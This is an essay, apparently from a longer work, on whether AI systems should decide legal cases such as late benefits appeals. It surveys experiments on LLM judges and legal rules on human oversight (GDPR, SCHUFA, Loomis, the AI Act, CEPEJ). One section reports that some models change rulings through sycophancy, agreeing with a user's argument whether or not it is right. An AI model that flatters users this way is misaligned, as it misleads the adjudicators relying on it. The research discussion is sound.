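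The argument that a human will notice what a machine misses is the weaker one. A risk score may miss the phone call, but a language model that reads the whole file can take it into account, and may read it more carefully than an officer with a queue. A human who doesn't have time to look gives the claimant no more attention than a machine would. The value of being heard by a person is harder to dismiss, since a patient being read to by a machine might still want a doctor to listen. It is also harder to establish, because some people with a late appeal would like a sympathetic hearing, while others would happily do without one if their money arrived sooner.

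Kant objected to equity itself, calling it "a mute divinity that must not be heard", and he thought mercy towards offenders was nearly always a serious injustice. A softened rule helps the man in hospital, but it may seem unfair to a woman who dragged herself out of bed to file on time.

### The dignity of the judicial office

Tamez and Symons separate the dignity that all people have, which no technology can reduce, from the social dignity that comes with a role. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of Cynthia, an appellate judge on her way to lunch, without knowing who she is. This insults her as a person but doesn't affect her standing as a judge. That standing depends on how she and others behave in the judicial setting, so she could lose some of it by handing over the work that earned it.

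American appeal judges have shown a similar concern for how the judiciary appears to the public. A federal district judge told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI as an adjunct in a Texas election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), three judges reviewing one of his rulings weren't sure whether he had been talking about that case, but still warned that the public must not get the impression that federal judges outsource their judgement.

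This argument is fairly weak on its own. Tamez and Symons accept that it might be good for some roles to lose dignity, and they think AI could make judges better by checking their biases. If claimants got equally good rulings sooner, and someone was still accountable for those rulings, the loss of prestige would mainly be a problem for judges. Public respect does help courts, since people are more likely to obey a court they respect. But it is worse for a court to keep its prestige by hiding how it uses AI than to lose dignity.

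### What human discretion costs

All these arguments compare AI systems with an adjudicator who listens, weighs and explains. Many real adjudicators fall well short of that, and the best-known evidence comes from American asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by immigration judges. Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Courts generally assign these cases at random, so differences between the applicants can't plausibly explain such a gap. Female judges also granted asylum considerably more often than male judges.

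Discretion can hardly account for a gap this large, and a defender of human judgement can't call both judges wise. If most of the Colombians had good claims, the first judge was sending people back to danger, and if most had bad ones, the second was ignoring the law.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation noise, and Tasioulas sets out their three types. The Miami gap looks like *level noise*, in which some judges are more severe than others in all kinds of cases. *Pattern noise* arises when judges differ over which cases deserve severity. *Occasion noise* arises when something irrelevant that day changes a single judge's decision.

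The most famous example of occasion noise is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) recounts that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests just after a food break, and that the rate fell to nearly zero before the next one. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out in 2011 that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last before each break, and those prisoners usually do worse, so hunger may have had much less to do with the drop. McKinney, in *How to hack a judge's brain with science*, reports a Louisiana study that linked the sentences of Black children to the results of a popular local football team. The asylum figures are better evidence than either study because the gap is so large and cases were assigned almost at random.

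A machine would remove most of the variation between judges, but it wouldn't necessarily remove bias. *Assessing Cognitive Biases* tested language models for the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person seem better in unrelated ways, and for the tendency to see victims as especially virtuous. The models showed a weaker halo effect than people do and a stronger victim effect, though the results differed a good deal between models and between runs. A tribunal that replaced its members with one such model would swap many inconsistent biases for a few consistent ones, which an auditor can at least measure and try to correct.

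Delay, McCormack's main complaint, is the other big drawback. Tasioulas cites a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Hasday (2025) argues in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that accuracy matters greatly for routine disputes, because the public may refuse to accept a cheaper and faster judge that makes more mistakes. That obstacle would disappear if robot judges proved more accurate than humans.

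Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), describe the choice as one between equitable and codified justice. Equitable justice relies on discretionary moral judgement in individual cases. Codified justice applies standard procedures to the facts and favours consistency over discretion. Codified justice is older than AI. The US federal sentencing guidelines, for example, turn the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record into a recommended range of months.

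Trading some discretion for consistency can be fair. If a tribunal accepted all late appeals from anyone who had spent at least two weeks of the appeal period in hospital, it would sometimes accept one from a claimant who could easily have filed on time. But every claimant would know the rule, and the result wouldn't depend on which adjudicator got the case. Most people would probably accept that trade for a filing deadline, and the tribunal wouldn't need AI to apply the rule.

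Re and Solow-Niederman worry that once a court has a machine that handles measurable facts well, any part of the law that the machine can't handle will start to look inefficient. They give the example of a rule that a killer must have had a "malignant heart" to be guilty of murder. A legislature could drop this moral element and define the crime by things that a computer can measure, and the machine would then apply the law perfectly because the legislature had rewritten the law to suit it.

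Others doubt that AI removes discretion. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticise judges and scholars who hope that language models will make legal interpretation less dependent on a judge's subjective choices. They call this a false promise. Their criticism fits Coan and Surden's idea that AI moves judgement elsewhere. The choice behind the two-week rule is at least public, whereas a choice built into a tool's standing instructions may be hidden.

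Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people have a general right to a human decision at all. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines four possible justifications for one:

- *Accuracy*: humans might make fewer mistakes, but in some tasks they make more. In bail cases, for instance, algorithms have predicted defendants' behaviour better than judges.
- *Participation*: people want to put their side of the story, but many human officials already decide without a hearing, and an agency can let people submit information to a machine.
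- *Individual reasons*: machines sort people into groups, but human officials do that too, and they often can't explain their own decisions accurately.
- *Harm to others*: machine decisions may have bad effects on society at large, but those effects vary too much from one system to another to support a right to a human in every case.

Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that has passed proper tests for accuracy and discrimination. His argument is strong against a general right to a human decision, covering everything from parking fines to prison, but weaker against a narrower claim. Answerability might justify requiring a human decision on a prison sentence even though it can't justify requiring one on a parking fine, and a person can accept this without accepting the general right.

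### Sympathy and precedent

A series of experiments has compared what influences the rulings of human judges and AI systems. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one legal issue. The researchers created four versions of the case by varying two factors. An earlier decision, though not a very strong one, either favoured the defendant or went against him, and his personal characteristics, which had no bearing on the legal issue, made him either more or less sympathetic.

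The rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and legal policy, and did not show the defendant's influence.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading language models, and compared its rulings with those of the 31 federal judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings but the defendant's character did not, which was the opposite of the judges' pattern. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had given the case to 91 students at elite American law schools and found that, like GPT-4o, they followed the law and disregarded sympathy.

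Posner and Saran tried hard to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary, which the language model Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, attributes this to something deep in the model's architecture, but an experiment on one model can't really show that.

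Posner and Saran think the judges decided better than GPT-4o. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, Posner and Saran call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because humans can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided like a student, and that few people believe students are better than judges at deciding cases.

This conclusion is premature. Students may be worse judges for many reasons, such as inexperience with witnesses, and still be right to ignore a defendant's character on a question where it is irrelevant. The precedent was also weak, so a judge could set it aside without acting lawlessly. If the judges were wisely departing from a rule, at least some of them would probably have defended the departure in their reasons. An appeal court can review a judge's written explanation of why a result is unjust, but it cannot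 review sympathy that the judge never mentions, and that sympathy may go to defendants who happen to look or sound like the judge.

Judges' official duties support the same conclusion. Rachlinski and colleagues note in *Heart Versus Head* (2015) that judges' oaths require them to put aside their feelings towards litigants. Norton says that if the law compels a bad result, she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps with a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider.

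But the law often makes sympathetic facts relevant. A sentencing judge may normally consider remorse or a dying parent, and under the good-cause rule, the tribunal member must ask what kept the man from filing. An adjudicator who ignores such facts is misapplying the law. Sympathy is a fault when it decides a question to which it is irrelevant. The war crimes appeal raised that kind of question, so it is a poor test of whether AI systems can exercise discretion.

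It's also unclear how strongly judges respond to sympathy in general. The 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, so each version had only about eight. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. Law and sympathy therefore leave a lot of the variation in the judges' decisions unexplained, which is less flattering to judges than if they had followed either one.

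Later work on AI systems has mostly found the same rule-following seen in GPT-4o. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on Posner's April 2026 lecture. In an experiment on which state's law should apply to a dispute, AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

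Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on discretion. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Human participants balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, so their rigidity isn't quite as fixed as Posner and Saran's summary implies. But a good-cause decision consists mainly of the kind of balancing these models did badly.

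Different instructions can make a language model behave very differently. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave models various juror profiles and showed them emotional statements by defendants. These simulated jurors formed early impressions that were hard to shift, and their verdicts varied with ideology and with their affinity for the defendant. Whether a model responds to sympathy may therefore depend on who writes its instructions.

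In the lecture, Posner said that in a close call he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". Weizenbaum had also compared computers' judicial decisions to coin flips, and he too cared more about who decides than about the outcome.

### How easily AI judges are persuaded

A good adjudicator is open to argument but doesn't side with the better advocate regardless of the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how language models handle this. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so a competent lawyer could defend either answer. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side. 20 model set-ups acted as judge, each reading the facts and one argument from each side, with advocates assigned at random.

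Since every advocate argued both sides of every case, a judge that ignored the advocates' skill should have let each of them win about half the time. For any pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that the same advocate always won.

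All 20 judge set-ups could be persuaded to some degree. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. With DeepSeek's chat model as judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in about 90% of trials. The large closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were harder to sway, and the stronger advocate won between 66% and 79% of trials in their most lopsided pairing. The other judges were two versions of DeepSeek 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano, two small Mistral models and two sizes of Qwen3, most of them tested with more than one reasoning setting.

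A low persuadability score isn't always a good sign. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it changed its ruling in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. It was apparently hard to persuade because it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the study, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the follow-up tests, changed its ruling in 11% of trials when the order was swapped.

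The follow-up is also relevant to whether an adjudicator can usefully argue with an AI adviser. Some newer models are less easily swayed than the ones Coan and Surden tested. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their rulings in only 6% to 19% of cases after a one-sided argument for the other party. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, changed 11% of its rulings when it saw only the new argument, but 55% when the conversation included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that training for helpfulness can produce. A member who argues with such a tool may get it to agree whether or not she is right.

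These results provide little evidence about whether AI judges are worse than human ones, because no human judges decided the same cases in the main experiment, and better lawyers surely win more often in real courts too. Some persuasion is also desirable. Advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal content mattered as well as style. The study also does not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Within most of the closed model families it tested, the larger model was harder to sway than the smaller one, so newer models may well do better, but that needs testing.

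The man with the late appeal has no lawyer and little English, and the agency may send in a polished submission. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that a more persuadable decision-maker, whether human or artificial, gives a greater advantage to those who can pay for the best advocates. An AI system that only reads the papers will have only what the man managed to write, while a human member can at least notice that he had no help and question him until his case is clearer.

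### Three questions, sorted

Suppose the tribunal charges a filing fee, set by a table according to the type of case. Working out the fee involves no weighing, so a machine that follows the table does everything the claimant could want, and no fellow citizen is needed. Consistency and speed matter a great deal here, and Huq's right to a well-tested machine decision seems to be enough, as long as a person can correct a wrong entry. The answer changes if the tribunal may waive the fee for hardship, because deciding what counts as hardship can call for the same kind of judgement as deciding what counts as good cause.

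Good cause involves several questions. A computer can settle the ones about dates. Whether the phone call took place depends partly on whether the man is believable, and he should be able to answer any doubts about him. Someone must also weigh how much his daughter's visits should count, and the models that Katz and Zamir tested were poor at weighing. Answerability and attention to the particular person are both reasons for a human to decide the last two questions. But the case for codified justice is also fairly strong, because the stakes are lower than in a criminal trial and a long queue harms everyone in it.

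One way to respect both sides would be to let the system accept late appeals but not refuse them. Someone whose appeal goes ahead loses nothing by not having a human decide on the deadline, and a human will still decide on their benefit. Most of the arguments for a human decision concern what we owe to the person who loses. The agency would have to defend some appeals that a careful member would have stopped, which would cost money, but a wrongful acceptance is easier to put right than a wrongful refusal. Members could then spend their time on the cases that the system didn't accept, provided they didn't treat the lack of acceptance as advice to refuse.

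Every argument for a human judge applies to a *prison sentence*. The sentence expresses the community's condemnation, so it matters that the judge belongs to the community and is subject to the same law. The law usually makes remorse and family circumstances relevant. The prisoner is also entitled to hear from someone who will answer for taking away years of his life. Inconsistency is also most disturbing here, since nobody should serve an extra five years because of which judge they got. Sentencing guidelines already address part of this problem by giving judges a common starting point and letting them depart from it with reasons. An AI system could similarly help by showing the range of sentences in comparable cases, but the judge should still choose the sentence, whether within or outside that range.

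## Finding out what the law requires of the human decision-maker

Once a tribunal has decided which questions a human should answer, it has to find out what the law already requires of that human. Many legal systems require a person to take part in the decision, but they differ widely in how they establish whether she has done enough.

Suppose a tribunal buys a system that drafts a complete ruling, with reasons, on every late benefits appeal, and one member signs 97 of every 100 drafts unchanged. A careful member could produce that figure by reading each file, questioning the claimant and reaching her own decision, then finding that the draft matches it 97 times. A hurried member could produce the same figure by skimming each draft and signing it unless something looks odd. A legal test of whether a member judged the appeals must distinguish between these two, which it cannot do if a signature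 is enough to pass.

No legal system applies every test, so the tribunal will have to move from country to country.

### Decisions by machine alone

The oldest rules forbid a machine to decide alone. Under France's data protection law of January 1978, courts could not base a ruling that assessed someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person, even in part. A weaker rule for administrative and private decisions prohibited using such a profile as the *sole* basis. An amended form of the rule for courts still binds French judges, but it covers only processing that evaluates someone's personality. It would apply to a system that rated how truthful the man with the late appeal was likely to be, but probably not to one that summarised his hospital records.

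The EU adopted the weaker version for everyone. Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive gave people the right not to be subject to an important decision based solely on an automated evaluation of them. In 1992, while the directive was still a proposal, the European Commission warned that results from sophisticated software look objective and beyond argument, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The word "solely" does little to prevent this role reversal, because an official who gives a result too much weight is still involved and still signs the decision.

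The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018 and binds every member state, keeps the word in its Article 22. The article covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which refusing to hear a benefits appeal surely has. It allows exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Germany's general law on administrative procedure, for example, lets agencies issue fully automated decisions when a legal provision permits this and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. German benefits law is looser. It allows full automation unless there is some reason for an official to look at the case individually, and three weeks in hospital ought to be such a reason.

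Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, Article 22 can apply to a ruling that a human signed, although a literal reading would exclude it. An organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The careful member meets that standard. The hurried member has the authority but doesn't consider the data, so her rulings may count as machine decisions despite her signature. The three drafts she changed show that she can depart from the system, but that meets only part of the standard.

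Those guidelines don't bind courts, although some judges have reasoned similarly. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court treated Uber's deactivation of certain drivers' accounts as automated because the staff involved had done little more than a symbolic act. A claimant who wanted to use this reasoning against a tribunal would probably have to raise it on appeal or with a body inside the judiciary. The GDPR applies to courts, but the ordinary data protection authorities aren't allowed to supervise them when they act judicially.

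Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it, and EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the rewrite. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies until the two sides pass a change to it.

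### How heavily the human relies on the output

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can apply even when a human makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

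The court disagreed in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

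This is the most promising European test for detecting role reversal, because it depends on how the human used the output. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Someone challenging the tribunal would argue that 97 out of 100 is also "almost all".

The comparison is inexact. A bank that turns down nearly everyone with a poor score is evidently acting on the score, whereas the careful member acts on the file and happens to agree with the draft. She doesn't draw strongly on the draft, even though her rulings match it just as often as her colleague's do. The court gave no method for separating reliance from agreement and didn't need one in SCHUFA's case. To separate them, the tribunal would need evidence of what its members decide when they haven't seen a draft.

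Applying the judgment to draft rulings would also extend it, since the case concerned a probability calculated from data about a person. The extension seems reasonable, because a fully drafted refusal leaves the human even less to do than a score does. If a court accepted it, the hurried member's tribunal would need a law authorising automated rulings, with safeguards for claimants, and it probably has no such law.

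### Whether the output settled the case

The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it had to decide whether a judge could consider a score from COMPAS, the tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The trial judge mentioned his high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the developer kept its method secret, and that using a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

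He lost, but the court limited the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge may use one to help decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it isn't the deciding factor. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurring opinion that the ruling permits judges to consider a score but not to rely on it. Her distinction is close to the earlier one between treating an output as evidence and treating it as an instruction.

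The court also required any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores to carry five warnings:

- The company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
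- Its developers designed it for decisions that prison authorities make after sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns some reasons to doubt the score in front of her, but not how far to discount it. The ruling also does not provide for anyone to check whether the warnings change what judges do.

The larger weakness is that the court accepted the trial judge's own account of how the scores had affected him. He said afterwards that they had only corroborated his view, and that he would have passed the same sentence without them. He may well have been right, but he could hardly have known, just as the federal judges in the war crimes experiment may not have known what swayed them.

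Both tribunal members could give the same assurance as the trial judge. The duty to state independent reasons would have been some protection in 2016, because a risk score comes without reasons and the judge had to supply them. A drafting system supplies the reasons too. The hurried member's ruling will discuss the hospital letter, the phone call and the daughter's visits because the draft did, and she will have formally satisfied *Loomis*. *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, but any court that applies its test to the use of language models will be checking little more than whether a human signed the ruling.

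### Whether the human is able to oversee the system

The EU's AI Act is less concerned with individual decisions than with the position of the person overseeing the system. Its human oversight rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in its current form, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

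- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation;
- stop the system.

The Act lists as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. A supplier can't avoid this classification by pointing out that a member signs the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement has no direct effect on the classification because it doesn't change what a system is for. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, preparatory work or improvements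 to something a person has already finished.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems in courts, including those that draft judgments and those that pick out precedents by analysing the facts of the case. Transcription and the collection of court fees are not high-risk. Sorting new claims by type is exempt as a minor task, but not if the system also recommends whether a case is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation later. Purely technical checks are still allowed, so in the late appeal a system could count the days, but recommending whether to excuse them would go beyond a technical check.

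Some of the other examples are more debatable. A tool that builds a timeline from the evidence falls outside the high-risk category because it organises the material without evaluating it. But an omission from a timeline may affect the ruling as much as a bad recommendation would. The Commission seems more justified in exempting a system that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions she hasn't dealt with. Lighter rules for such a system give courts a reason to choose the better arrangement, in which the machine checks a decision the judge has already made.

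The adjudicator's employer also matters. The draft guidelines treat a body as a judicial authority if it is independent, is established by law and makes binding decisions in the administration of justice. An appeal tribunal would normally count, but an official who rules on late appeals inside the benefits agency would not. Her system may still be high-risk under a separate entry for tools that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The courts entry doesn't cover lawyers' own tools, because a party's lawyer doesn't act on the court's behalf.

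None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for courts and benefits agencies to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed and doesn't depend on technical standards being ready. If a tribunal installs its drafting system before that date and doesn't significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. This gives a tribunal that dislikes the rules a reason to install a system early.

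Article 14 will bind suppliers and courts once it applies. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding even in final form, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act's strongest statement about judges, in *Recital 61*, isn't binding either. It says that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties, as Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) also notes in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*.

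Article 14 doesn't distinguish between the two members, because it concerns what the system enables them to do, and they use the same system. If the screen explains the draft's limits and has a button for rejecting it, the supplier has probably complied, whether members reject 3 drafts in 100 or none. Courts that use high-risk systems have a related duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time to read the file, and a claimant's lawyer could argue that it does, but the Act doesn't specify how much time.

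The wording on automation bias is weaker still. The system must allow people to "remain aware" of the tendency, but a member can be aware of it and still sign forty drafts in a morning. Legislators have also relaxed a general duty to train staff that has applied to all AI systems since 2025. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development.

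These gaps follow from the Act's approach, which Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, traces to product safety, a field of private law, whereas the duties of judges come from constitutional and administrative law. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* lists issues the Act doesn't directly address, including the use of AI in discretionary decisions and the difficulty of giving reasons for what an opaque system produces. Product safety law can ensure that a system has safeguards, but other rules have to deal with people who don't use them.

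### Whether the judge handed over the reasoning

Courts have tended to focus on who did the reasoning. Carnat describes court automation as a de facto delegation of power, an idea that the American law professor Danielle Citron applied to public agencies in 2008. Carnat also mentions judges in Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India who have used ChatGPT.

The Colombian case led to one of the first constitutional court rulings on the subject. In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had to decide whether a health insurer must pay for an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether autistic children were exempt from fees for therapy, and he included its answers in his ruling. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found that he had not violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting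 the chatbot. The court added that AI may not replace a judge in assessing evidence, reasoning or deciding, and that judges must be open about using it and check what it produces. The judgment, which is a precedent for Colombian courts, also ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines.

The order of events saved Padilla, because he had formed his view before he saw the AI's output. Neither tribunal member can rely on that if the draft is already on the screen when she opens the file. The careful member could establish the same order by writing down her provisional view in a line or two before reading the draft, which would take a minute and leave a record. The hurried member would have no provisional view to write down. So this test does concern how the member judges, although a court that applies it needs some evidence of the order besides the judge's word.

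The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), part of the Council of Europe, has published more detailed advice. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Under CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), judges should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI. Its outputs never bind judges, who may choose not to receive suggestions. The parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling AI helped to produce. The guidelines are advisory, but they draw on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the member states.

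If the ban on delegating legal reasoning is read strictly, both members violate it, because the system wrote the reasons in all 97 rulings. But CEPEJ also expects systems to propose drafts in the last phase of a gradual introduction, in highly standardised procedures with settled precedents, provided that humans still do the analysis and approve every output. The two positions are compatible if "reasoning" means working out the answer rather than typing it. Under that interpretation, only the careful member complies.

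The tribunal would still have chosen the wrong kind of case, because CEPEJ recommends pilot projects on matters such as payment orders and standard fines, where all the evidence is in documents. The phone call in the late appeal may need a hearing. CEPEJ also wants full human intervention, with AI limited to technical support, in matters that affect fundamental rights or involve people who lack legal capacity. These would include some disability claims.

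A few of the recommendations are hard to apply. One is that judges should adopt a critical and "even dissenting" attitude towards the system's proposals. This is sensible advice, but no appeal court could check whether a judge had the right attitude. Another passage suggests that procedural law should determine in advance when the system runs, so that judges don't have to switch it on. That is hard to reconcile with their right to opt out, because if a draft appears automatically with every file, a judge can decline to follow it but can't easily avoid seeing it.

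CEPEJ's rule that judges should never have to justify departing from an AI proposal deserves more attention than it has had. If a tribunal member had to write a paragraph whenever she rejected a draft and nothing when she accepted one, she would have a reason to accept. The rule removes that reason. *Loomis* requires a judge who has taken the score into account to give independent reasons. A tribunal could adopt both rules. The member would then have to give the claimant the ordinary reasons for her ruling whatever the draft recommended, but would never have to explain why she departed from the draft.

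China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in December 2022. Under its principle of assisted adjudication, AI may not decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances, and AI results are for reference only. Users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time. The opinion is court policy, not a statute, but lower courts have good reason to follow it. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, the court's president, repeated the position in his report to the national legislature on 9 March 2026, saying that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

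The statement about responsibility lets a claimant know whom to blame, based on who signed the decision, and it applies equally to both members. The statement that AI may not decide in the judge's place is about judging, but applying it requires some way to find out whether a judge has let AI decide. Ji already took this official position into account when he forecast that judges would come to rely on the drafts, so stating it more firmly doesn't answer him.

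### Can people do what these rules expect?

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks most rules of this kind are based on a mistake. He reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from the machine's output, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. The tests above include all three kinds.

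Green first argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In the studies he reviews, people often follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and explanations of how a system works don't reliably help. He then argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool that would otherwise look too flawed to use. When the tool makes a mistake, the agency can blame the official who failed to catch it. This is an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but here the law helps to create it.

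The tribunal could go wrong in this way. Lawyers warn its managers that the drafts sometimes overlook facts, such as a phone call that only the claimant remembers. The managers reply that a member reviews every draft, and nobody pursues the objection, even though no one has checked whether members notice such omissions.

Green's claim about ability probably doesn't apply to all adjudicators. Much of the research he draws on concerns predictions and risk scores, and it often tests ordinary people, not experienced judges with a file and a hearing. A member who decides before she sees the draft isn't being asked to do anything unusual. But the argument about legitimacy holds even if human oversight sometimes works, as long as agencies benefit from promising it without having to show that it does.

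One reply is that legislators can make the duty testable, as the AI Act already does in one case. When police or other users identify someone with a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition in a public place, they generally may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An inspector can check whether two people did this, though not how carefully. No comparable rule protects someone whose appeal a tribunal refuses based on an AI draft.

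Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, goes further in the same direction. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the policy requires. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. This would move the burden from the member, who currently has to catch every error, to the managers who bought the system.

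CEPEJ recommends something similar for courts but can't enforce it. It says courts should introduce AI in phases, compare results with and without it, look for bias in the decisions and study how people use the system. They should move to more advanced uses only after a positive evaluation, and be able to go back if the system doesn't improve the service. To apply this, our tribunal might give members some files without drafts, or plant a few errors in the drafts to see how many they catch.

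Duties that can be tested also have problems. If managers treated a low rate of changes as a sign of laziness, members would soon learn to make needless edits, and a careful member who made few changes would look worse than one who edited for show. Tests that measure individual judges can also threaten their independence. Since 2019, French law has made it a crime to reuse judges' identities from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict how they work. A court's confidential records of its own drafts may fall outside that ban, but judges elsewhere might object to such records for the same reasons. A tribunal could meet much of this objection by publishing only its overall results and using individual results only for training.

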